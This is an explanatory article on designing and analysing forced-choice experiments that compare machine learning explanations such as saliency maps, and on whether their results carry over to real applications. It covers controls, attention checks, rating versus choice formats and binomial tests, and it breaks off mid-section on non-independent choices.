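# Forced-choice experiments for comparing machine learning explanations, and whether their results carry over to real applications

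## What is a human-grounded forced-choice experiment?

A forced-choice experiment compares explanations of machine learning models. An explanation is information for a person about why a model produced a particular output. A participant sees two explanations of the same output and must pick the better one. Researchers repeat the comparison over many participants and outputs, then report which kind of explanation participants picked more often. The experiment is human-grounded because real people judge the explanations, although they do so on a simplified task and usually outside any job in which someone would need the explanation.

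In a trial, a participant might see a photograph of an airplane in the sky and the label "airplane", which came from an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes). Beside the photograph are two saliency maps, which are copies of the photograph with colour over the pixels that, according to some explanation method, contributed most to the label. The colour covers the airplane on one map and the sky on the other. The participant must click on the map that they think explains the label better before moving on to the next photograph.

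The airplane example comes from *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020), which reports that some methods mark the sky where a person would rather see the airplane marked. The researchers ran trials of this form with 455 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and kept 4,970 responses. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier, much smaller study with nearly the same design. The researchers showed 250 photographs to 13 people who knew nothing about the field. Each photograph came with its class name and two unnamed saliency maps, one from Grad-CAM++ and one from its predecessor, Grad-CAM. Participants selected the map that best described the object or answered "same", so the choice was not strictly forced. The researchers divided one point per photograph according to the answers. Grad-CAM++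 received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08, and "same" 84.23.

As the authors describe them, neither task specified who would use the explanation, what decision that person had to make, or what would follow from a wrong decision. Such judgments are context-free, and this causes most of the difficulties with forced choice.

### What the participants compare

Saliency maps are a form of feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its contribution to the output. The features are pixels or regions in a photograph and words in a text.

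Two attribution methods can disagree about the same network for quite technical reasons, as the two maps in the Grad-CAM++ study did. An image network computes a stack of grids, the feature maps $A^k$, whose cells respond where some visual pattern $k$ occurs. Both methods build the saliency map for a class $c$ by adding up these grids with weights:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM computes the weight $w^c_k$ by averaging, over all cells of the grid, how strongly the class score reacts to a change in each cell. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give a toy case with 80 cells and three patterns that fill 15, 4 and 2 of them. The weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern almost disappears from the map, even though each of its cells matters to the score as much as a cell in the larger patterns. Grad-CAM++ reweights the cells so that all three patterns show up equally.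 Participants therefore see two colourings of the same object, a patchier one from Grad-CAM and a fuller one from Grad-CAM++.

Two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, appear often in the literature. LIME makes many altered versions of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

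Explanations can also take the form of rules, examples or free text. The Anchor method searches for an if-then rule that predicts the model's output with high precision, and Jeyakumar and colleagues found that it sometimes attached sentiment to neutral words such as "with". Explanation by example shows the participant the training items that most resemble the input in the network's internal activations, such as three other airplanes at a similar angle. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that explains in a free-text sentence why a bird belongs to the class "scarlet tanager". Unlike a caption, which only has to describe the bird, this sentence has to justify the label.

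### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the term "human-grounded" in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers mostly judged explanations by the standard "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who does what | Cost | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
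| Application-grounded | Experts in the domain do the real task, or a shortened version of it | High: the experts' time, their pay, and careful experimental design | This explanation helps these users with this task |
| Human-grounded | People, often without special training, do a simplified task | Moderate: a larger pool of participants at lower pay | People cope better with one kind of explanation in general, or under a controlled condition such as time pressure |
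| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part; a formula scores the explanation | Low | A method does better on a measure that earlier human studies have validated |

The standard example of the top level is a doctor who diagnoses patients with the explanation available. The experimenter measures the quality of the diagnoses, and Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped.

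The Grad-CAM++ paper also includes an example of the bottom level. The researchers multiplied each photograph by its saliency map, so that only the highlighted parts remained visible, then fed the result back to the network and recorded how far its confidence fell. On the ImageNet photographs, the average drop was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM, where a smaller drop is better. Nobody had to look at a map to get these numbers. They concern faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and they don't measure whether the explanation helps a person. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that researchers who rely on such scores implicitly assume a link to human understanding.

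Doshi-Velez and Kim describe human-grounded experiments, the middle level, as simpler ones that "maintain the essence of the target application". The simplified task is therefore a proxy, and its result is supposed to stand for the result on a real task. A forced-choice study with no particular use in mind doesn't meet this condition, because it has no target application. Doshi-Velez and Kim recognize this problem and say the key question is how to judge an explanation's quality without a specific end goal. They answer that the evaluation should ideally depend only on the explanation's quality, which assumes that explanations have a quality apart from their use.

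Nearly ten years on, the taxonomy still organises the field. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) traces current classifications back to it, and *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, however, reduces it to two classes, human-grounded and functionally grounded, and calls the human-grounded class the gold standard for showing that explanations assist people. This puts a radiologist reading scans and an online worker clicking on airplanes in the same class, so the question of whether a study of the online worker can substitute for a study of the radiologist no longer arises.

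Few papers on machine learning explanations include a study with people of any kind. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7%, had run a human study. *Position* (2026) surveyed a different set of papers, which excluded human-computer interaction venues, and found that 11% had user studies and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. A forced-choice study with a few dozen volunteers is therefore more human evidence than most of these papers offer.

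### The same photograph, three tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim list three examples of human-grounded tasks: binary forced choice, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In the last two, participants do something quite different from choosing between two options, even when the photograph is the same.

In forward simulation, the participant sees the airplane photograph and one saliency map and has to predict which label the classifier gave. If the classifier mistook the airplane for a ship, the correct answer is "ship". Participants can guess the label of an easy photograph without looking at the map, so experimenters include pictures that the model gets wrong. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did this with photographs of horses and cats. For each class, the test set had three images that the network labelled correctly and four that it got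 wrong, and participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct prediction.

A score for this task can isolate what the explanations add. In an experiment that Mucsányi and colleagues recount, participants first studied $K$ images together with the model's labels and explanations, and then predicted the labels of new images. With $f(x)$ for the model's label and $\psi(x)$ for the participant's prediction, the score is

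$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

where the denominator is the accuracy of people who studied the images and labels without explanations. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see the photograph, the map and the label, and say what would have to change for the classifier to give another label. For example, they might consider whether replacing the sky with water would change the label from "airplane" to "ship", or whether the wings would have to be altered. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) used a similar design. Its participants saw two versions of a picture, each with different patches visible, and predicted which one the classifier would label with more confidence.

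If the classifier actually recognises airplanes by the sky behind them, the map with the coloured sky is the accurate one. It should help in both simulation tasks, because participants who take it seriously will expect the classifier to struggle with an airplane on a runway. In the forced choice, however, participants will probably reject it because it looks wrong.

In both simulation tasks, participants' answers can be checked against the model's own behaviour. Forced choice has no such answer key, and an experimenter could not easily write one. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that there is generally no true explanation available to check a method's output against, and that the method would be unnecessary if there were. Pinto and Paquette (2024) conclude in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that forced choice roughly approximates plausibility (how convincing an explanation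 seems to a person) but does not evaluate faithfulness. They rate the simulation tasks higher on faithfulness, but caution that with a very simple model, a participant may succeed by matching patterns without understanding what the model is for.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" for a choice between explanations, but psychologists use "two-alternative forced choice" for any task in which a participant must pick one of two answers. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) uses the psychologists' phrase for a task in which people chose between two labels that the AI might have given. That task has a correct answer and is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation.

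### Face validity, with numbers

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe forced choice as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". In psychological testing, a test has face validity if it looks, to people who take it or glance over it, as though it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a written quiz on road signs looks like a test of driving, but someone who cannot steer may pass it. Testers want face validity because people resist tests that seem irrelevant, but do not take it as evidence that the test works.

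In a face-validity check of an explanation, a researcher looks at a saliency map, sees that it highlights the airplane, and finds that reasonable. A forced-choice experiment moves this judgment from the researcher, who has an interest in the answer, to many people who do not know which method produced which map. This is an improvement because it shows how widespread the impression is and how strongly it favours one method. But the participants see only the photograph and the map, so adding more of them does not add information about the inside of the network.

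Guided Backpropagation, a method whose maps show crisp outlines of objects, showed how badly impressions can mislead. Mucsányi and colleagues recall that it looked like a breakthrough when it appeared, as if the classifier had been locating the objects all along. Other researchers then replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed what the network had learned. The maps grew noisier but kept their outlines. The method was behaving much like an edge detector, and a person could not have discovered this by comparing maps on a screen.

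### What a win entitles one to claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation", as in the rest of machine learning, where applied work has to succeed in its application and work on core methods has to do well across benchmarks. A forced-choice study can therefore support the claim that people in general find one style of explanation better than another. To show that an explanation helps doctors, researchers need to test it with doctors making diagnoses or, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's view, at least run a human experiment with a closely related task. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not say how close the task must be, and they list designing simplified tasks that preserve what matters in the real one among the field's unsolved problems.

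Authors differ in how much they conclude from people's preferences. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that their results do not show any method to be inherently superior, only which methods appeal most to people without knowledge of machine learning. *Bounded logit attention* (2021) reports that 62 unpaid volunteers clearly preferred its image explanations to those of an established method, and takes this as "strong evidence" that the new method would be a useful tool.

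An explanation method that wins a forced-choice experiment may not be the best one for a specific application. The result transfers if it carries over from the experiment to that application. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and a measure in each cell of how well the method served people at the task. A context-free forced-choice study ranks the methods once, without reference to any of these tasks. If the order of the methods were much the same for every task, that one ranking would be enough for everybody. If the order changes with the task, for example with the user's expertise or the time available, the ranking may be wrong for a particular application.

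## How is a choice between two explanations set up?

A participant may click on one of two saliency maps because of the explanation method, or because the map has a brighter colour scale, is sharper, or is on the left. The click alone does not show which reason applied, so the experimenter has to rule out reasons other than the method before the study begins.

A hypothetical study makes the design decisions concrete. A team has a classifier that identifies bird species in photographs, and two attribution methods, A and B, that draw saliency maps for it. The team recruits 60 lay participants and shows them all the same 20 photographs. Below each photograph are the classifier's label and two maps, one from A and one from B. Participants must pick one map for each photograph, so the study produces 60 × 20 = 1,200 choices.

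### Keeping everything but the explanation the same

In the bird study, both maps in a pair are for the same photograph, classifier and label. An attribution method can draw a map for any species on the classifier's list, so the team uses the same label for both, say "northern cardinal". If one map were for "scarlet tanager" instead, the two would explain different labels. If the maps were for different photographs, people could choose one just because its photograph was easy.

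Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, suggest how much harder the judgment becomes when the inputs differ. They used forced choice to compare methods that repaint a photograph in the style of a given painting. In one stage, both images in a pair came from the same photograph and painting, and in another they came from different ones. Additional annotators repeated some of the comparisons, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. For the question about the overall result, kappa was 0.547 with the same inputs and 0.416 with different inputs. It fell by a similar amount on the other two questions. The researchers accepted the lower agreement because they wanted a single ranking of all 864 images, which a comparison of two explanation methods does not need.

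Holding the model constant is harder when the new method changes the model itself. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) wanted explanations that cite features people understand. They trained one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on a dataset's five most informative features, and another on five informative features that people had also rated as understandable. Participants then compared a sentence about one forest with a sentence about the other. In a medical dataset for predicting who smokes, the understandable set included age and weight, while the other set had serum creatinine and Gtp, a liver enzyme.

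The two forests were almost equally accurate, but such models can still reach the same output for different reasons or disagree about an individual. A participant who chose the sentence about age and weight may have found it easier to read, or may have thought that a model that uses age and weight is more sensible. The choices can't distinguish between these reasons, but they do show which combination of model and explanation people say they understand better, which was the researchers' aim.

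The experimenter also has to select the photographs. For some of them, A and B will produce nearly the same map, and participants forced to choose can only guess. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, 2026) describes this problem in a system that learns what kind of explanation people want by asking them to compare explanations of puzzle steps. Many of the system's comparisons involved similar explanations, so the paper introduces a better strategy for picking pairs. In an evaluation, however, using only the photographs on which two methods differ most would exaggerate how much the choice of method matters. The bird team therefore draws its photographs at random and keeps the pairs of similar maps.

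### One format and no names

All maps in the bird study have the same size, colour scale and transparency. The raw scores of two attribution methods rarely cover the same range, so the team rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, if A's scores went up to 1 and B's went up to 50, a shared colour scale would leave A's maps almost blank, and participants would choose B for a reason unrelated to where the colour appears. The drawback of rescaling is that a map with weak scores everywhere looks as vivid as a map with strong ones.

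A template serves the same purpose for explanations in words. Rossberg and colleagues' sentences state the prediction, list the features that supported it in order of importance, and add any features that counted against it as a caveat. Both forests used five features, which kept the sentences to a similar length. Otherwise, people might choose an explanation only because it is shorter.

Some studies compare explanations in different formats. Jeyakumar and colleagues covered images, text, audio and sensor recordings. Their crowd workers preferred explanation by example in every domain except text sentiment classification, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words. A row of similar training photographs differs from a coloured overlay in both format and underlying computation, so the workers' choices don't show whether they preferred the format or the computation. This hardly matters to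 an app designer choosing a format, but a researcher who wants to claim that one algorithm finds better reasons than another has to present both in the same format.

The experimenter also hides the names of the methods, because participants with some training might favour a name they know or guess which method the researchers invented. Lay participants won't recognise "SHAP", but even neutral labels are a problem, because someone who decides on the third photograph that "Method A" is better can keep choosing A for the rest of the session without looking at the maps. The maps in the bird study therefore have no labels.

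### What the question asks

Participants may choose differently from the same pair depending on whether they are asked which explanation is clearer, more convincing or more useful. Suppose the photograph shows a cardinal at a garden feeder. Map A colours the whole outline of the bird, and map B colours its crest and part of the feeder. Many people would call A clearer because it is tidier. Someone who knows that cardinals have crests may find B more convincing. B would also be more useful to an engineer who suspects that the classifier has learned to recognise feeders, provided that the map is accurate.

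Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition has participants choose the explanation they find "of higher quality", which leaves open what quality means. Deng and colleagues asked three questions about each pair of images: which better combined the photograph's content with the painting's style, which captured the style better, and which preserved the content better. In 18,747 comparisons, the answers about style and content favoured different images, and the overall answer matched the style answer in 80.3% of these. One method, USO, ranked first for content but near the bottom on the other two questions, so the overall question alone would have hidden its strength. The researchers deliberately did not ask which image was more appealing, because the answer depends on people's favourite colours and subjects.

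Defining the terms for participants narrows the question further. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), participants rated explanations of what a single neuron in an image network responds to, scoring three properties separately. A concept was aligned if it appeared in at least some of the image regions that activated the neuron, precise if it was neither too general nor too specific for those regions, and relevant if it seemed to help tell the classes apart. The concept "animal" for a neuron that responds to cats could score well on alignment but badly on precision, a difference that a single question about quality would not show.

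A study's conclusion should match the question its participants were asked. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) asked participants which saliency maps were most helpful for understanding a network's prediction, and concluded that their method "yields explanations humans actually find most useful", although the participants had not used the maps for anything. Rossberg and colleagues, whose participants selected the explanation they understood better, are more careful. They note that this is subjective understanding and suggest that later studies measure comprehension objectively.

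The question chosen for the bird study is "Which picture makes it clearer to you why the computer gave this label?" The words "to you" discourage participants from guessing what an expert would say.

### Left, right and the order of the trials

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) thoroughly document the controls in their study. Participants saw two solutions to a packing problem, in which a solver had assigned items of various sizes to bins of limited capacity, and chose the one that was easier to understand. The solutions came with no explanation of how the solver had found them, but the trial has the same structure as one that compares two explanations. Both solutions in a pair solved the same problem and were equally good, so participants had no reason to prefer one for packing more. Position can also affect the choice, because people don't treat the two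 sides of a screen alike.

Across all trials, participants chose the left-hand solution about 56% of the time. Some of that could be due to which solutions happened to appear on the left. But even when two solutions did not differ on any measured property, the researchers' statistical model estimated only about a 45% chance of choosing the right-hand one.

If the bird team always put A on the left and its participants had the same lean, A would collect about 660 of the 1,200 choices against 540 for B, even if the maps were equally good. The remedy is to swap sides. Let $p$ be the share of choices that A would get without any side effect, and $b$ the amount by which being on the left raises a map's share. If A is on the left half the time, its share is

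$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+b)+\tfrac{1}{2}(p-b)=p$$

and the lean cancels, as long as it is equally strong for both methods. The team balances the sides in two ways. For each photograph, 30 participants see A on the left and 30 see it on the right, so that no photograph favours a method. Each participant also sees A on the left in 10 of the 20 trials, so that someone who clicks on the left every time adds ten votes to each method.

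The order of the photographs also needs to be randomised separately for each participant. People get tired, and they learn, or think they learn, what the study is about. If the first few pairs happen to contrast a neat outline with scattered spots, participants may adopt neat outlines as their standard and judge later pairs by it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A random order does not stop anchoring, but it prevents the same few pairs from setting the standard for everybody.

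Some examples can appear more often than others even when the materials are counterbalanced, as Rossberg and colleagues found, so it's worth checking how often each example was shown before counting the votes.

### Should the classifier's mistakes be included?

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the evaluation should ideally not depend on whether the associated prediction is correct. This is a reason to include some wrong predictions, since an explanation that looks good only beside a correct label may do little to help someone find errors. Rashid and colleagues took the photographs for their user study from a set in which the network's first choice was always correct, so the preferences they recorded concern only correct predictions.

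The participant's task is harder to define when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it labels a cardinal "scarlet tanager", another red bird. A map that colours the red breast explains the mistake well, but most lay participants won't notice the mistake and will judge the map as usual. If the classifier labels a heron "duck", they will notice, and some will pick the map that marks what they think the classifier should have looked at, rather than the one that better explains why it produced that label.

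The bird team includes 16 correct predictions and 4 wrong ones. The team warns participants in the instructions that the computer sometimes gets the species wrong, and asks them to judge how well each map accounts for the displayed label, whether or not it is correct. It doesn't mark the wrong labels because nobody would mark them in real use. It plans to count the choices for the four photographs with wrong labels separately. These 240 choices are enough to notice if the preference reverses, but four photographs are weak evidence about mistakes in general.

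### Practice trials and attention checks

Without practice, participants are still working out what they are supposed to do during their first few choices. Pegler and colleagues first had participants solve seven packing problems themselves, and anyone who missed the best result saw an optimal solution next to their own. Participants then made four practice judgments, followed by 25 further judgments. Solving the problems gave them experience of the difficulty that a solution is supposed to resolve, and few studies of machine learning explanations could offer equivalent experience.

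Deng and colleagues gave participants an illustrated page about content and style, followed by a short interactive tutorial. Rashid and colleagues asked participants after the task to confirm that they had understood it, when any misunderstanding would already have affected their answers.

Training can also teach people what to prefer. If the instructions show a map with a crisp outline as an example of a good explanation, participants will prefer crisp outlines. The bird team explains what the colours mean and gives participants three practice pairs without feedback.

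Forced-choice trials have no wrong answers, so experimenters have to add attention checks, which are trials with a correct answer, to detect careless participants. In two of Pegler and colleagues' 25 trials, the two solutions were identical, and participants were supposed to press a separate button for duplicates. The researchers excluded anyone who failed both of these trials, pressed the button on two or more ordinary trials, or did not finish. Of the 87 people who completed the study, 73 remained.

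Three further trials tested consistency. Someone who finds solution X easier than Y, and Y easier than Z, should also find X easier than Z. Of the 73 participants, 64 passed. Passing is weak evidence of consistency, because a person who clicks at random would pass 75% of the time. The three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and only two are inconsistent.

An attention check should catch inattention without penalising participants for their preferences. Excluding anyone who picks a map that looks obviously bad, such as one with all its colour in an empty corner of the sky, can remove careful participants. The classifier may really have used that corner, and a participant who allows for this is paying more attention than the others. The bird team instead adds two trials to the original 20, in which the text under the photograph tells participants to choose the map on the left.

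Experimenters should fix the rule for excluding people in advance, as Pegler and colleagues did when they publicly registered their plan. Deng and colleagues discarded about a third of their submissions in quality control, keeping 264 of 407. If researchers exclude that many people after looking at the votes, the choice of rule could determine which explanation wins.

### Forced choice or ratings

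People can also rate each explanation on a scale instead of choosing between two. Rossberg and colleagues tried both formats in one study, randomly assigning each participant to one of them. In the rating group, 59 people scored explanations on ten items, for a total between 10 and 50. In the choice group, 60 people each made five forced choices per dataset. Besides the medical data, participants judged explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would change companies.

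| | Telephone customers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the understandable explanations in the ratings | 1.03 points (p = .171) | 0.08 points (p = .851) |
| Forced choices for the understandable explanations | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Estimated probability of choosing them, after allowing for differences between participants | 64.5% | about 71.5% |

The forced choices showed a clear difference on both datasets, but the ratings showed no significant difference on either. The researchers attribute this partly to the greater sensitivity of paired comparisons and partly to noise in the rating scale, which nobody has validated. This fits the usual argument for forced choice, which is that one person's 4 out of 5 is another's 3, and choosing between two things avoids the problem. Some people in this study did give much higher scores than others, whatever they were rating. For the medical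 data, these differences between people accounted for almost 80% of the variance not explained by the type of explanation.

Differences between generous and strict raters can't fully explain why the ratings showed no difference between the two kinds of explanation. Every participant in the rating group scored both kinds, so the analysis could account for how generous each rater was, and the difference still did not appear. On the medical data, the 95% confidence interval for the difference stays within one point of zero, on a scale that spans forty points. If the ratings are accurate, the two kinds of explanation were nearly equal, yet one of them received two-thirds of the choices.

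Both results can be right, because a forced choice records the direction of a difference but not its size. If all 60 people in the bird study found A's maps slightly clearer than B's, A would win by 1,200 to 0. To judge whether a difference matters, researchers also need a measure of its size. The two groups also answered different questions, since the scale covered several aspects of quality, while the choice concerned only which explanation people understood better.

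### Letting people say "no difference"

Many forced-choice studies deliberately leave out a "no preference" button. Deng and colleagues did so to make participants judge every pair, because the button could let them give up too early on hard decisions. Without it, however, participants who have no preference must still pick an explanation, and their answers look the same as those of participants with a firm preference.

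The Grad-CAM++ study, which let participants answer "same", shows how much a result can depend on whether that answer is allowed and how it is counted. Grad-CAM++ received 44% of all points, which is less than a majority. It would have received 61% if participants had been forced to choose and had split their undecided points evenly, or 66% if the researchers had dropped those points. Only the 44% figure reflects that participants saw nothing to choose between a third of the time.

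*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which compares ways of collecting opinions for systems that adjust their settings to a person's taste, gives some evidence for the extra button. Participants who compared two items and could express indifference spent less time per item, went through fewer rounds, and were more satisfied than those who rated single items. The two interfaces also differed in the number of items on the screen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the button. In a more elaborate interface, participants considered the answer "I don't know" the least useful feature. People seem to value being able to call two things equally good more than being able to say that they can't tell.

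As a compromise, Pegler and colleagues made participants choose a side but let them answer "slightly" or "definitely". More than two-thirds of the answers were "slightly", and a plain binary choice would have recorded these the same way as "definitely". The bird study keeps the plain choice because Doshi-Velez and Kim describe that form, but adding the two grades would have few drawbacks.

### Ranking several explanations at once

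Each added method increases the number of pairs to compare. Four methods make six pairs per photograph, but a participant who ranks all four at once supplies all six comparisons in one trial.

Rashid and colleagues did this to compare their own attribution method, ShapBPT, with Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP that divides the image along a rectangular grid. ShapBPT instead merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger regions, so its maps follow the shapes of objects. The participants were 20 graduate students with a technical background in machine learning but no deep knowledge of explanation methods. They ranked the four maps from most to least helpful for each of four photographs (a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench). The researchers hid the names of the methods and varied the position of the maps.

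| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP on a grid | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT came out well ahead on average. In pairwise tests, it was clearly ahead of SHAP on a grid, but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's abstract still treats the study as confirmation that people prefer ShapBPT, although Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and preliminary. Its main weakness is that it used only four photographs, so the 20 participants' rankings reveal a fair amount about those images but very little about how the methods would compare on others. The paper also describes the 80 rankings as independent judgments, but they are not, because each person supplied four of them. The analysis of the choices has to allow for this.

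Ranking also takes more effort. Comparing two maps takes a quick look at each, whereas ordering four means keeping several comparisons in mind, and people may put little thought into second and third place. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, just giving people more items to rate or rank did not significantly improve the results over simpler interfaces. When a study compares only two methods, as the bird study did, ranking them is the same as choosing one.

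### Attention to the most visible difference

Probably the most serious fault of side-by-side choice is that people look for a difference between the two explanations, and the first difference they see may have little to do with what the experimenter had in mind. None of the controls so far deals with this.

Participants in the ShapBPT study said they liked the winning maps because the maps were clear and crisp, with little noise and no blur. These reasons are about how the maps look. A crisp map may well be easier to read, which would count in its favor, but participants could have given the same reasons for liking a crisp map that highlighted the wrong region.

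Pegler and colleagues can quantify something similar because they calculated in advance how the solutions differed. One measure was how closely a solution followed the obvious procedure of taking the largest bin first and filling it with the largest items that fit. Another was how simple the contents of each bin were. The third was whether the display listed bins and items in order of size, which is purely a matter of presentation because the same packing can be listed in any order. A one-standard-deviation increase in complexity lowered the odds that a participant would choose the more complex solution by 27% for departures from the obvious procedure, 21% for complicated bins, and 31% for a disorderly display. Presentation was at least as strongly associated with being judged "easier to understand" as the structure of the solution was.

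The exact order is uncertain because the three estimates are close and their margins of error overlap. Together, the measured properties explained only about 8% of the variation in the answers, so most of what influenced people's choices remains unknown. But the participants had practised, understood the problem and had no time limit, and they still made half of their choices in less than about 7.5 seconds. Crowd workers with less preparation are unlikely to look beyond surface features more often.

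The bird team could blur A's maps until they are as soft as B's, so that nobody chooses A for its sharpness. But if sharpness is part of what A gives its users, the experiment would then compare B with something nobody intends to use. The team should equalise the sharpness if it wants to know which method marks better regions. If it wants to know which finished map people prefer, it should leave the maps alone and expect sharpness to affect the choice. The invented study leaves them alone, so a win for A will mean that people preferred its maps as users would see them.

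Showing two explanations side by side creates the contrast between them, but people at work usually see one explanation at a time. This difference is a problem when the result has to transfer to an application.

### Three designs that look alike

Researchers also use two-way choices for questions other than which explanation people prefer. On a participant's screen the designs can look nearly the same, and each produces a percentage, but the percentages don't mean the same thing. For the bird classifier, they could take these forms:

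| Question to the participant | What differs between the options | Right answer | How an explanation method does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which map makes it clearer why the computer gave this label? | The explanation method | None | People choose its maps |
| Which of these two classifiers would you trust with new photographs? | The classifier | The classifier that is more accurate on new photographs | Its maps lead people to the better classifier |
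| Which of these two new photographs did the classifier more confidently call a cardinal? | The photograph | The classifier's own record | Its maps lead people to more right answers |

In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked people to choose between classifiers rather than explanations. They trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One did better on held-out posts because it had learned quirks of that collection, but it did worse on web pages from elsewhere. Crowd workers saw explanations of both, and most identified the classifier that worked better on the web pages. The explanations that revealed the bad classifier were useful even if a worker found them absurd.

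Selvaraju and colleagues used a similar test for Grad-CAM in 2017. Participants saw visualisations from two image networks, for photographs that both had classified correctly, and judged which network seemed more reliable. They could answer on a graded scale with a neutral midpoint, so this wasn't strictly a forced choice. They tended to favour the network that was more accurate overall. Because participants were choosing between models, results like these aren't evidence that users prefer LIME or Grad-CAM, though people sometimes cite them that way.

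Tests with an answer key have a longer history outside machine learning. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues, 2020) describes how vision scientists use two-way choices in recognition tasks, for instance by asking viewers whether they have seen a chart before. The researcher knows the right answer, so the score measures how well people perform.

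Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues applied this idea in 2021 to feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made to excite a particular unit in a network as strongly as possible. Participants studied such images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. The network's activations determined the correct answer. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. As a baseline, the researchers also tested ordinary photographs that strongly excite the unit, and accuracy with these was 92%.

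In that experiment, 50% correct would have meant that people learned nothing from the explanations. In the bird study, if A gets 50% of the choices, people may be indifferent between the maps, or half of them may strongly prefer A and the other half B. People's 92% accuracy in the earlier experiment shows that they learned something true about the network. If method A got 92% of the choices in the bird study, that would show that nearly everybody liked its maps better, but the maps could still be wrong.

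## How are the choices turned into a result?

Suppose the bird study ends with method A receiving 660 of the 1,200 choices, or 55%. The team balanced which side of the screen each method appeared on, so a habit of picking the left side can't explain A's lead, but chance might. Even if people had no preference and clicked at random, they would rarely split exactly 600 to 600. The team has to work out how far chance alone could plausibly move the count from an even split, and the answer depends heavily on what it treats as one independent observation.

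### The test against 50%

The usual null hypothesis is that every choice has a 50% chance of going to A. If the choices are also independent of each other, the number that A receives follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,200 tosses of a fair coin. The binomial test gives the probability of a count at least as lopsided as the observed one. With this many choices, a normal approximation is close enough:

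$$z = \frac{0.55 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1200}} \approx 3.5$$

Chance would produce a split this uneven, in one direction or the other, about once in 2,000 studies.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows which preference rates are compatible with the data. The simplest version is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$$

which for the bird study runs from about 52% to 58%. Even at the top of that range, A would win fewer than six choices in ten. Small samples give much wider intervals. In a survey of 107 people about the output of language models, *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports a preference share of 39.1% with a margin of 9.2 points either way.

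The same arithmetic in reverse gives the number of choices a study needs. If the true rate is $p$, and the team wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level, it needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent choices. That is about 194 for a true rate of 60% and about 780 for 55%, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the sample. Few researchers seem to do this calculation. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), a review of 220 user studies, found that most gave no justification for their sample size.

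### Twenty choices from one person

Each participant in the bird study made 20 choices, and one person's choices are not independent of each other. Someone who likes crisp maps will keep choosing the method that produces them. If each person picked the same method all 20 times, the 1,200 choices would contain no more information about people's preferences than one choice from each of the 60 participants.

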